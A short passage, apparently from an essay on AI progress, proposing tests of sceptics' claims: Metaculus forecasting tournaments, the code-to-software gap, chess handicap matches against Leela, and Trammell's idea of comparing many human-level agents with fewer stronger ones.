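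The sceptics' case would be stronger if AI kept improving on general tests while its results in these fields barely changed. The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments for AI systems, which could show whether smarter models gain much on questions about events many months away. A lasting gap between code and finished software would also support the sceptics, especially if it remained after AI took over the reviewing. Their claim that people with AI can compete with AI alone is easy to test in chess. Organisers could let players start a rook ahead and use a weaker chess program, then see whether Leela still won.

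Trammell suggests giving ever larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find out when extra agents stop helping. Researchers could also test a small group of more capable agents with the same total computing power. If the large groups did as well, human-level copies could be nearly as powerful as a superintelligence in that kind of work. If the small group solved problems that no number of weaker agents could, the step beyond human level would matter much more.
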